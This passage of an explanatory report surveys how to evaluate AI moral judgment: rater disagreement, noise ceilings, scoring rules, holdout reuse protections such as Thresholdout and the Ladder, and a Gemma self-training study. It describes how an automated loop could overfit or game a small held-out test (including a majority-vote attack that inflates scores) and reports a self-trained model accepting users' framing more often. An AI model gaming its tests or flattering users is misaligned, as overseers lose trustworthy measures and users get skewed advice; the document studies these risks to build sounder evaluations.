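Larger panels help most on the 75–25 cases. On the nearly even cases, a panel of 51 raters would still return the minority verdict nearly a quarter of the time. A developer can save money by starting with five raters per case and adding ten more only where the first five split three to two. In this set that would happen on about 180 cases, so the developer would need about 6,800 verdicts instead of 15,000. However, five raters give only a rough idea of how opinion divides on the remaining cases.

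In practice nobody knows the true shares, and small panels make people look more united than they are. Three raters can only split three to none or two to one, so the majority share is always at least 67%. When the true split is 55–45, the majority share in a panel of three averages about 75%. A developer who treats these observed shares as the true ones will set the ceiling too high.

Lourie and colleagues devised a correction that first uses the whole dataset to estimate how often people are united or divided. It then combines that estimate with the votes on each case to work out which true shares are plausible, and averages the best possible score over them. In simulations with three raters per case, the estimated ceiling for accuracy was off by about 1%.

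The rate at which raters agree does not give the ceiling either. Machidon and colleagues had three people judge each of 500 items taken from the ETHICS benchmark. Pairs of raters agreed 88.1% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. With that rate of agreement between raters, the ceiling would be about 99% if the disagreement were spread evenly over the items, and about 88% if it were all concentrated on items where people split evenly. The models could therefore have reached the ceiling or be about ten points below it.

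### How a model can beat the typical rater

Two randomly chosen people give the same verdict with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², because they can both say "wrong" or both say "not wrong". This is never higher than max(*p*, 1 − *p*). In the set of 1,000 cases, two people would agree on about 781, while a model that always gave the more popular verdict would agree with a random person on 850. The model does better without any deeper moral insight, because it never gives the less popular verdict and a real person sometimes does.

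*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) demonstrated this effect in simulations. Two artificial raters labelled items with some randomness, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The model's agreement with the raters on new items was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.58.

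The model's advantage grew when the raters differed systematically. If one rater tended to say yes and the other no, the model learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. But the model needs access to the information the raters use. When Richie and colleagues hid a factor from the model that counted half as much as the main one, and the raters were otherwise alike and consistent, the raters agreed with each other more than with the model.

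Real data show the same pattern. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* discusses a language model trained on the consensus about which emotions a text expresses. The model predicted that consensus better than 87% of the people whose labels formed it.

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate various behaviours are in various situations, such as laughing at a job interview. The study covered 555 combinations, with about 40 ratings for each. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average rating than those of any participant. Three later models beat between 96.0% and 98.7% of participants.

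The comparison favours the models, because the researchers asked them to predict the average rating but asked people for their own opinions. Strimling and colleagues defend it by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what their society accepts. That is reasonable for belching in a lift, but less so for a moral verdict, since someone who condemns a popular practice isn't trying to guess what others think. The models also made similar mistakes to one another, and some were large. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73 for reading in church, while people gave it an average of 6.43. So even a revision that agrees with the panel more than most raters do can be badly wrong on particular cases.

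### Averaging over similar cases

A flexible model can also correct a strange result on one case by learning from others like it. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, trained a neural network on about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online game about unavoidable car crashes. In each of these decisions, an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

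In one dilemma, the car was heading for four people, and swerving would kill a dog and three cats instead. According to the data, 99.4% of the 649 players chose to kill the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, with equal numbers of humans and pets, only 11.3% to 25.5% of players made that choice. The network predicted 16.8% for the first dilemma, which is far more believable. Agrawal and colleagues call the 99.4% noise, but chance differences in who played can't explain a gap that large among 649 people. Something probably went wrong when the game presented the dilemma or recorded the answers.

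With small samples, the network predicted choices less accurately than simple models that added up a value for each character, and it overtook them only as the sample grew. It eventually predicted 76.8% of individual choices correctly. A lookup table of the more common choice in each dilemma would have predicted 80.4%, which the researchers call an empirical upper bound. But they scored the table on the same decisions they used to build it, so the true upper bound is probably lower.

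A thousand held-out cases are too few to train such a network, and training the model under test on them would defeat their purpose. Developers can still compare a case with the rest of its family. If raters condemn Maya in eleven of her twelve cases and excuse her in the other, where her conduct looks no better, developers should have new people judge that case. They shouldn't replace the label automatically, because a small detail can rightly change a verdict.

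### Random error and shared error

Averaging the raters' scores tends to cancel opposing errors, as when one rater is too strict about promises and another too lenient, but it preserves any prejudice they all share.

A neural network's predictions helped Agrawal and colleagues notice that Moral Machine players protected criminals less than other people. The researchers confirmed this in a new experiment, where participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. Anyone who thinks a criminal's life matters as much as another person's will regard this as an error, and collecting more answers would only measure it more precisely.

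*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* applies the Condorcet jury theorem to pooled moral judgments. Under the theorem, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each member is more likely than not to be right and they err independently. With fifteen raters, the majority is right about 79% of the time if each has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 21% of the time if each has a 40% chance. The paper argues that ordinary people aren't reliable on complicated trolley problems, so there is no reason to expect their pooled answers to be better than a typical person's.

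The table of panel sizes therefore shows how well a panel represents the population it came from, not whether that population is right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) likewise notes that, for labels in general, combining several people's labels greatly reduces random variation but leaves it unclear how far the result is from the true answer.

### Four ways to score disputed cases

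Nine raters condemned Maya and six excused her, so the developer could drop the case. Rawls would approve, since he wanted only verdicts that competent judges share. Dropping disputed cases rewards a model for getting settled questions right, which suits a test used as an alarm. But it also ignores the raters' views on unsettled questions. If a fifth of the raters use wheelchairs and only they object to how a story treats a disabled man, the developer would drop the case because they objected.

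Dropping disputed cases also raises the score without improving the model. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), which isn't about morality, all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A language model making yes-or-no judgments scored 0.93 on those items, but 0.755 on items where no verdict had a majority. Developers who drop disputed cases should say how many they dropped.

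A second option is to give the model a point for matching the majority. This is easy to understand, but a minority of 40% has no more influence on the score than a minority of 1%. If the same people are outvoted on case after case, the model can disagree with them every time and still get full marks.

The third option is to compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread of the raters' answers. The developer asks the model about the case many times and calculates

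*D* = |*h* − *m*|,

where *h* is the share of raters who say "wrong" and *m* is the share of the model's answers that do. The distribution score for the whole set is the average of *D* over the cases, and a lower value is better. Lourie and colleagues recommend total variation distance for this purpose, which is the same as *D* when there are only two possible verdicts. In Maya's case, *h* is 9/15, or 0.6.

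| The model says "wrong" | Matches the majority? | *D* |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times out of 15 | Yes | 0.40 |
| 9 times out of 15 | Yes | 0.00 |
| 6 times out of 15 | No | 0.20 |
| Never | No | 0.60 |

The two rules can rank models differently. The model that always condemns Maya scores higher under the majority rule than the one that condemns her six times, but lower under the distribution score.

The distribution score counts every rater's verdict, including careless and cruel ones. If 5% of raters excuse an act of torture, the model scores best by excusing it 5% of the time, which nobody should want. The score also rewards a model for giving inconsistent answers when raters are divided, although a person who has thought about Maya's case and reached a view doesn't keep changing it.

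Lourie and colleagues also point out that a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "wrong" may be sure that people are evenly divided, or may expect them to agree but not know which way. They trained models to express these two kinds of uncertainty separately. A developer could ask a chatbot for its own verdict and then, separately, for its estimate of how many people would share it.

The fourth option is to score by group. Suppose ten raters come from one country and five from another, and the case is about a son who moves his elderly mother into a care home against her wishes. Two of the ten raters in the first country say he did wrong, as do all five in the second. The overall vote is eight to seven in his favour, so under the majority rule a model that excuses him gets the point. Scoring by group shows that the model agrees with one country's majority and disagrees with the other's.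 A developer who tracks each group's score can see whether a revision gained agreement with one group by losing it with another.

This rule discards the judgments of the two people in the first country who condemned him. Its result also depends on which groups the developer chooses, because the same raters might divide differently by religion or by whether they have cared for an elderly parent. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* cites a warning that individual differences can't be reduced to demographic groups.

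When the test is used as an alarm, scoring clear cases against the majority judgment is good enough, because very few raters disagree with it. On divided cases, scores by group and the distribution score help show what has changed. A better distribution score is not a good reason to accept a revision, because a model can improve that score by imitating the variety of human opinion without judging any better.

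### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues used a distribution score on the Moral Dilemma Dataset, their collection of 1,618 rewritten forum posts with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. They asked each model about a dilemma once for every human judgment of it, then compared the share of the model's answers that called the behaviour acceptable with the share of human judgments that did.

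The average gap was about 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. A "council" that combined answers from different models had the smallest gap, at 0.22. The models matched people well where at least 90% of the forum agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, where the larger side had 50% to 60% of the vote, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce people's judgments only when people strongly agree, which worries them because people are most likely to want advice on the unclear cases.

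However, the gap would increase with disagreement for any model that has settled views. A model that always gave the more popular verdict would have a gap of about 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. The dataset has nearly equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement, so this model's average gap would be about 0.25, the same as the GPT models'. The result is good evidence that the GPT models don't reproduce the range of human opinion, but much weaker evidence that their judgment gets worse on hard cases, because nobody knows what the right verdicts are.

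The researchers also tried to close the gap by changing the prompt. They identified the values people mention when discussing each kind of dilemma, drew a random sample of those values for each answer, and told the model to judge by them. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. On the most divided dilemmas, they report a fall from 31 points to 5. That last figure is surprisingly low, because with 32 independent answers to an evenly split dilemma, chance alone would leave an average gap of about 7 points even if the model's probabilities were exactly right.

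Even with that doubt, the experiment shows that instructions alone can greatly improve a distribution score. The model's training hadn't changed, and it was applying values the researchers had given it. A self-improving loop could produce a similar gain by teaching the model to vary its answers.

### Who the raters are

All these scores measure agreement with particular people, and different people would have produced different labels. In a related task from *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five annotators used the same detailed instructions to decide whether passages contained moralising language. The two students, who had been on the project for a few months, found it in 23–24% of the passages, while the three more experienced researchers averaged 38%.

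The experienced researchers also agreed with each other the most. They may have become better at the task, or learned the project's way of judging cases. A developer can nearly always raise agreement by recruiting similar people and training them together. That raises the noise ceiling and makes the labels look more reliable, but it may only replace visible disagreement with a shared bias. High agreement is more reassuring when the raters have different backgrounds and haven't discussed the cases.

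Many moral datasets collect judgments from narrow groups of people. Machidon and colleagues drew their raters from a pool of five people. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their judgments come from an English-language forum, whose members are comfortable discussing their private lives online and probably reflect Western norms. A model could closely match such a group's judgments and still be poor at predicting what people elsewhere think.

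In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) compared 20 models with two international surveys of moral attitudes, covering 55 and 39 countries. They named a country and a topic, asked the model to recall the local norms, and had it rate how acceptable the behaviour was there. The best models' ratings correlated at about 0.90 with the national averages in the larger survey. But across all the models, the correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones.

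Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may have narrowed the difference. The researchers also counted people who declined to answer as neutral, which could distort the averages in countries where many people declined. Still, a difference of 0.21 is large enough that developers shouldn't assume a model that scores well with American raters will also score well with Indian or Nigerian ones.

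Developers should therefore decide whose judgments they want before recruiting raters, and report that choice with the score. They also need enough raters from each group they intend to report on. If a group supplies a fifth of the raters, a panel of fifteen includes only three of its members. If the group is split 75–25 on a question, at least two of those three will hold the minority view about 16% of the time. Developers can recruit more people from smaller groups to make those groups' labels more reliable, then weight the answers if they also want an overall score that reflects the population.

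## How often can the same held-out set be reused?

Each score reveals only a little about the labels, but a self-improvement loop may produce hundreds of revisions to score. Chance makes even one comparison harder to interpret than it looks, and the problem grows with the number of comparisons.

### One comparison

In the thousand-case example, the revision gained 60 cases and lost 42, which raised the number of matches from 850 to 868. If the revision were no better at matching the panel, each of those 102 changes would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test divides the surplus by the square root of the number of changes:

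(60 − 42)/√(60 + 42) = 18/√102 ≈ 1.78.

The gain falls just short of 1.96, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, which a split of 61 to 41 would have passed. Chance alone would produce a surplus this large, in either direction, slightly less than 10% of the time.

The developer has to compare the two models case by case because they mostly succeed and fail on the same cases. The 808 cases both got right and the 90 both got wrong can't show which model is better. The standard error of the difference between their scores, 85.0% and 86.8%, is about 1.0 percentage point when she compares them case by case, but would be about 1.6 if she treated the scores as coming from two unrelated sets of cases. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on how to score machine learning contests, uses a paired test for the same reason.

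McNemar's formula treats the changes as independent, but cases from one family tend to change together, so the formula tends to overstate significance. If the changes came in blocks of three from the same story, all in the same direction, there would be only 34 independent changes and the statistic would be 6/√34, or about 1.03.

Random flips have the opposite effect. Suppose 50 of the 102 changes, 25 each way, are flips that occur when someone asks a model the same question again. Asking each model several times and taking its usual answer would remove most of them, leaving about 35 gains and 17 losses. That is a net gain of 18, and 18/√52 is about 2.50. Repeated runs cost much less than new labels, so developers should try them first. With single runs, they would need about 2,500 unrelated cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size.

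### The luckiest of twenty revisions

Suppose the loop produces twenty revisions, none better than the starting model. Each would match the panel on 85% of all possible cases, but its score on these 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If their errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 2.1 points too high on average, matching the panel on 871 cases instead of 850. The developer would see a gain of 21 cases although nothing had improved, and that revision would score about 85% on fresh cases.

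This effect is smaller for revisions of one model, because their errors are rarely independent. Two models that each match 85% of the labels, with independent errors, would differ in whether they match the label on about a quarter of the cases. If any two revisions differ on only 10% of the cases, the winner's advantage from luck falls to about 1.3 points, and if they differ on 2%, it falls to about 0.6.

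Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how similar 66 photo-labeling programs were in their errors. On average, two programs were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Models generated by automated searches over settings or designs were also highly similar, which is encouraging for anyone running a self-improvement loop.

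However, the revisions' similarity doesn't remove luck that they all share. If the starting model happens to score a point too high on this set, its revisions will also score most of a point too high. The developer can still rank them, but she can't trust their scores as estimates of how they would do on new cases.

### Adaptive reuse

So far the developer has only used the scores to pick the best revision. In adaptive reuse, she also lets them guide what she tries next. For example, revision 7 is stricter about lateness and matches the panel on four more cases. She steers the loop toward more strictness, and revision 8 gains another two. Perhaps lateness is worse than the first model rated it, or perhaps this panel included several strict nurses. After fifty rounds, the model may have picked up many quirks of these labels. Unlike leakage in pretraining, this can happen even if the cases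 never leave the developer's computer.

When *k* models are chosen without looking at their scores on a held-out set of *n* cases, the largest error in those scores grows roughly as √(log *k*/*n*). When earlier scores guide the choice of later models, it can grow as √(*k*/*n*). Going from 10 models to 1,000 multiplies the error by about 1.7 in the first case and can multiply it by 10 in the second.

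Blum and Hardt show how someone can inflate a score this much without knowing anything about the cases. She submits random answers to every yes-or-no case, many times. About half of these submissions score above 50% by luck, and she keeps those and answers each case by their majority vote. The vote combines their small advantages into a larger one. With 1,000 cases, this method scores about 57% after 100 random submissions and about 71% after 1,000, but its accuracy on new cases is still about 50%.

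A loop that keeps every small gain does something similar by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They kept attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, though no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Checking each attribute against the held-out set, which seems like a precaution, inflated the score because the same set was then used for the final test.

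### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose limiting what each question to the held-out set can reveal. Applied to moral cases, their method, Thresholdout, would work like this:

1. The developer divides the judged cases into an open set, which she can use freely, and a closed set, which only a scoring program can read.
2. She submits a revision, and the program calculates its agreement score on both sets.
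3. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, say 4 points adjusted by a little random noise, the program returns the open-set score. She learns only that the closed-set score is close to it.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the closed-set score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

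The noise hides the influence of any single case, an idea from methods for publishing statistics without exposing personal data. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When the researchers made 20 attributes informative, their procedure still found a good classifier.

In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that count against the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this condition as the method's limitation. A loop that often overfits will use up its budget quickly.

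The proof also requires far more data than any moral test will have. Suppose a developer wants answers accurate to 5 points for 100 revisions, with up to ten charges and a 5% risk of any failure. With the proof's constants, she would need about 55 million cases. Dwork and colleagues say such settings aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with much looser settings, but a developer with 1,000 cases would have no guarantee. A 4-point threshold would also usually hide a gain of 1.8 points from her.

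### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method reports a new score only when a revision beats the best previous score by more than a set margin. The new score is rounded and becomes the one to beat. Otherwise, the developer sees the old score again. She can't exploit small fluctuations because she never sees them, and the reported score can rise only a limited number of times because each rise must exceed the margin and the score can't pass 100%. With *k* models and *n* held-out judgments, the worst error grows as the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, so going from 10 models to 1,000 raises it by less than half.

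One version calculates its own margin by comparing the new model with the previous best case by case. In the running example the margin would be about ten cases, so the program would report 868. If the next revision matched on 873, the program would probably report 868 again. This margin is one standard error, which is looser than the 5% test that the gain to 868 failed. Blum and Hardt describe it as a heuristic.

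In a test of the majority-vote attack with 4,000 labels, ordinary scoring gave badly inflated results, while the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from picking the luckiest of the random submissions. On 1,785 real entries to a contest about photo quality, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as ordinary scoring.

Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder that matter for a small moral test. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that it can overfit severely when the sample is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder needs data in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds. A loop that explores ten branches, each with its own best score, is like a contestant with ten accounts, so all the branches should share one Ladder.

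The Ladder also can't be used to detect a drop in the score. If a revision fell to 600 matches, the program would still report 868. SparseValidate, another of Dwork and colleagues' methods, is better suited to this. The developer asks a yes-or-no question each time, such as whether the score has fallen below some limit, and the program allows only a few "yes" answers. With 100 questions and at most two "yes" answers, only 5,051 sequences of answers are possible, compared with about 10³⁰ without that limit. A long run of "no" answers therefore reveals very little about the labels.

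### Reuse has done less harm than the theory allows

By 2019, researchers had tested models for nearly ten years on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, published that year, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

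The drop in accuracy on the new tests doesn't fit the pattern expected from overfitting. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old tests, so their gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old tests corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. When they varied the share of paid workers who had to agree that an image fitted its label, average accuracy changed by about 14 points. They concede that reusing the old tests could have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, which their method can't detect.

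*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 contests on the website Kaggle, where contestants see their scores on one part of the test data and a hidden part decides the winner. Most of these contests split the data randomly, so neither part should be harder. In one contest, the visible and hidden scores stayed close despite over 35,000 entries. The best entries showed some signs of overfitting, typically worth less than one percentage point. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of contests, also finds that the two scores generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variation in some contests.

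This is good evidence that the worst case rarely happens in ordinary competition. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder.

### Does this carry over to a loop that searches automatically?

A moral test would be much smaller than most of these. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. Their outliers included contests with test sets of 90, 100 and 209 examples, and one with about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. A thousand moral cases from 100 families would, like those recordings, be less independent than their number suggests. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to estimate the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within one point, provided nobody chooses the models adaptively. With a thousand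 cases, even a single model's score has a margin of error of about 2.2 points.

Yes-or-no labels are also easier to overfit than labels with many options. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) show that in the worst case the number of scores needed to inflate a result by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of possible labels. Their best attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, gained only about 3 points from 5,000 scores. They also cite an older result that well-chosen guesses can recover every label in a yes-or-no test of *n* cases from a number of exact scores proportional to *n*/log *n*. For 1,000 cases, that means hundreds of scores, which an automated loop could collect in an afternoon.

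A loop is unlikely to plan such an attack by accident, but it can record every score exactly and act on differences that a person would ignore. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a mild human version in a contest to detect the Higgs boson in physics data. One team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its visible score, and it led the visible ranking but finished eighth on the hidden data.

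Mania and colleagues' finding that automated searches produce similar models suggests, by contrast, that reuse is less risky. But those searches varied settings and designs, and an AI agent that reads the scores and reasons about what the panel seems to like has more ways to adapt. The contest evidence therefore suggests that occasional reuse is safe enough, but it doesn't justify giving a loop exact scores from a small moral test in every round. Experiments on actual loops are better evidence of whether that is safe.

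### Filtering with a test and training on it

Some AI safety researchers argue that using a test to reject finished models is very different from training models to pass it. Suppose 10% of candidate models have good moral judgment, and the test passes 90% of good models and rejects 90% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 90 good ones and 90 bad ones pass, so a pass raises the chance that a model is good from 10% to 50%.

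Suppose instead that the developers train every candidate until it passes, and that a small change is enough to get a bad model through. All 1,000 candidates pass but only 100 are good, so passing is no evidence that a model is good. In the first case the developers replaced a failing candidate with a new one, but here they alter it, and learning to pass is easier than becoming good.

| | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass | Share of passing models that are good |
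|---|---|---|---|
| 10% good, test used as a filter | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| 10% good, all trained to pass | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 10% |
| 1% good, weak test used as a filter | 8 of 10 | 396 of 990 | 2% |
| Training on the test raises good models to 60% | 600 of 600 | 400 of 400 | 60% |

In the third row, filtering achieves little because good candidates are rare and pass only twice as often as bad ones. A second 90% test would raise the first row's 50% to 90%, but only if its errors differed from the first test's. Running the same test again would mostly pass the same bad models.

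Real self-improvement loops fall somewhere between filtering and training. If each revision starts from the last one that passed, and the scores influence the next attempt, the candidates aren't independent. Twenty revisions from one loop may also share a fault, so rejecting nineteen of them could still leave that fault in the twentieth.

Others reply that some measures are more useful for training than as held-out tests. The chance that a passing model is good depends on how common good models were before testing and how well the test separates them from bad ones. Training on a measure may therefore be worthwhile even if it ruins the test, as long as it makes good models common enough. In the last row, training raises the share of good models from 10% to 60%. The test is then worthless, but the developers are still better off than with the 50% they got from filtering. If training had raised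 the share only to 30%, filtering would have been better. Some measures may also be most useful early in training, when a model is too weak to fake a good result. In addition, a company that can afford only one training run can't keep discarding models that fail.

This reply seems right about moral judgments in general. A company with plenty of them should train on some, since they may teach the model something. But unless it has held other judgments out of training, it can't know whether training raised the share of good models to 60% or left it at 10%. The reply therefore supports collecting more judgments for training, but gives little reason to train on the ones reserved for testing.

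### A schedule

The 100-family specification set out earlier has 60 clear families and 40 unsettled ones, with half of each kind reserved for the final test. The developers could use them like this:

| Set | Cases | When to score | What the developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 clear families, 300 cases | Every revision | Only whether the score is below a limit fixed in advance |
| Validation | 20 unsettled families, 200 cases | Every fifth revision, at most 20 times | A new score only if it beats the previous best by the Ladder's margin |
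| Final | 30 clear and 20 unsettled families, 500 cases | Once, after all choices | Everything, including individual verdicts |

If the starting model matches the panel on 294 of the 300 alarm cases, the limit might be 280. If a revision falls below that, somebody has to read the changed cases to find out why. Reading them reveals far more than a score does, so the developers should then treat those families as open and replace them. They should do the same with any validation cases that someone reads to explain a gain.

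The validation set is the weak part of this plan. If the starting model matches human judgments on 75% of these 200 cases, its score has a standard error of about 3 points if the cases are unrelated, and more if results within a family of cases are correlated. The set can help developers reject a poor revision, but not choose reliably between two good ones. Expanding it to the 10,000 cases that Roelofs and colleagues suggest would take about 25,000 hours of rating at fifteen raters a case, so most developers will be able to detect only large improvements.

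People outside the team that runs the loop should hold the final set. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each one to a validation set after use. Here the 50 final families would become the next round's alarm and validation sets, and the old alarm and validation sets could go into training. Each round would then need 50 new families, or 1,250 hours of rating. At the 25 new families a year suggested earlier, the developers could make one properly tested claim about a finished model every two years.

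## What have experiments on self-trained models found?

No known study has put a model through many rounds of moral self-training and scored it after each round against private, considered human judgments. Researchers have run parts of that experiment, mostly on small models and with public benchmarks. Some trained a model on its own moral arguments or labels, and others trained a model on the opinions of a different model. A team at Anthropic let AI agents improve models, then checked those models on hidden tests.

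### A model that judges its own arguments

In the experiment most like a moral loop, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small version of Gemma 4, Google's open model, by having it argue dilemmas from classic novels and judge the results. They reasoned that a model that learns to argue well should also learn to judge well.

A larger Gemma model found 185 dilemmas in *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. It also wrote out each dilemma's two conflicting duties as logical statements. A logic program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, which removed dilemmas with an easy compromise and left 156. The small model had to argue each of these separately from five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, which made 780 tasks. Each task went like this:

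1. The model wrote eight arguments.
2. It compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, and chose the better one each time after considering logic, persuasiveness and the handling of objections.
3. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
4. The training program combined the results into a strength for each argument, and took something off for arguments longer than the group's average.
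5. The program adjusted the model to make the stronger arguments more likely.

The judge was always the current model, so it changed along with the arguments over 48 updates. The reward used no human verdicts on any dilemma.

### Consistency and validity

A verdict is consistent if it stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options. It is valid if it is right, or at least passes the best available check. A model that condemned everyone in every story would be perfectly consistent, but many of its verdicts would be invalid.

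Inconsistency does limit validity. Suppose every case has two options and one right answer. If reversing the options flips the model's verdict, the model is right in one order and wrong in the other, so if a share *f* of verdicts flip, its accuracy across both orders is at most 1 − *f*/2. Training lowered the flip rate on disputed scenarios from 14.3% to 6.6%, which would raise this maximum from 92.9% to 96.7%, though the model's accuracy could still have gone up or down.

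De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured the two properties separately, on three benchmarks unlike the training dilemmas. Each MoralChoice scenario presents a difficult situation and two possible actions, such as helping or refusing to help a terminally ill mother who wants to die. The team used its 680 disputed scenarios and 587 of its clear ones. ELEPHANT consists of 1,391 posts in which people ask for advice about everyday conflicts. MORABLES consists of 709 fables, and the model must choose which of five morals fits each one.

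| Measure | Property | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice, disputed: verdict flips with the order | Consistency | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| MoralChoice, clear: verdict flips with the order | Consistency | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| ELEPHANT: advice is hedged or indirect | Directness | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| ELEPHANT: model sides with whoever tells the story | Validity | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| ELEPHANT: model accepts the user's framing | Validity | 5.2% | 7.5% |
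| MORABLES: model picks the right moral | Validity | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became steadier and far more direct. It recognised ambiguity in 19.1% of the disputed scenarios, up from 16.0%, so it hadn't simply stopped noticing moral conflict. But it sided with the narrator about as often as before, accepted more of users' assumptions, and did worse on the fables.

### How good are the validity measures?

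ELEPHANT tests whether a model sides with the narrator by presenting each conflict from both sides. Suppose Maya asks whether she was wrong to break her promise to drive her neighbour to hospital, and then the neighbour asks whether he was wrong to be angry about it. A sycophantic model tells each of them that they were right and the other was at fault. These verdicts contradict each other, so the problem can be seen without an answer key. Swapping the order of the options doesn't detect this kind of inconsistency.

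Accepting the user's framing is harder to measure. If someone asks how to make his sister apologise for ruining his birthday, a reply full of tips assumes that she ruined it. The model under test judged its own replies for this fault, and a larger Gemma model with fixed weights judged them again. The larger model found the fault in 54.3% of the original model's replies, compared with 5.2% by self-assessment. Both judges found that it became more common after training, so the increase is believable, but the true rate is very uncertain.

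Only the fable scores compare the model's answers with a reference answer. They fell by 3.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8). However, finding the moral of a fable is partly reading comprehension, so a model could get worse at it without getting worse at judging people's conduct. The clear MoralChoice scenarios would have been a better test because annotators agreed on the right action. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues report how steady the model was on those scenarios, but not how often it agreed with the annotators.

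Their study is therefore good evidence that verdicts can become steadier without becoming more valid. It is weaker evidence that self-training damages moral judgment.

### Where the steadiness came from

The model had mostly learned a style of writing. On its second pass through the dilemmas, it used "must" and "should" 24% to 49% more often than on its first, depending on the assigned theory, and used "because" and "although" less often. Of the stylistic features the team tracked, the reward favoured "must" and "should" the most. The model doesn't seem to have learned the theories any better. When assigned Kant's ethics, it used 18.9 Kantian words per thousand, down from 21.9.

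The team also made the original model steadier without any training, by showing it four worked examples before each question. With examples chosen to discourage the faults they were measuring, its flip rate on disputed scenarios fell to 2.1%, and it sided with the narrator in 26.8% of cases instead of 45.3%. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. With examples chosen at random, the flip rate still fell to 4.3%, while acceptance of the user's framing rose to 81.4%. Because four random examples can lower the flip rate this much, a low flip rate is not a good sign of moral progress.

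De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach one, and that what the user has already said is the easiest premise to start from. This explanation fits the results, but they haven't tested whether the two changes happen together during training.

The model's moral verdicts became steadier after training, but its judgments of which argument was better became less consistent. On pairs of arguments written by people, it failed to settle on a winner in 33.5% of cases before training and 47.3% afterwards, mostly because its choice changed when the arguments were presented in a different order. When it did settle on one, it was as accurate as before. This could become a serious problem in a longer training loop, because unsettled pairs count as ties, which give little information about which argument to reward. A developer who checked only the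 model's moral verdicts would miss this drop in reliability.

The team also trained two variants. In one, training shaped the model's private reasoning as well as its visible answers, whereas in the main experiment it shaped only the answers. The other used model-written dilemmas instead of ones from novels. Both variants became about as steady as the main model and sided with the narrator more often than it did, by 3.7 and 4.6 points. The variant with trained reasoning recovered 2.1 points on the fables but stayed below the original model.

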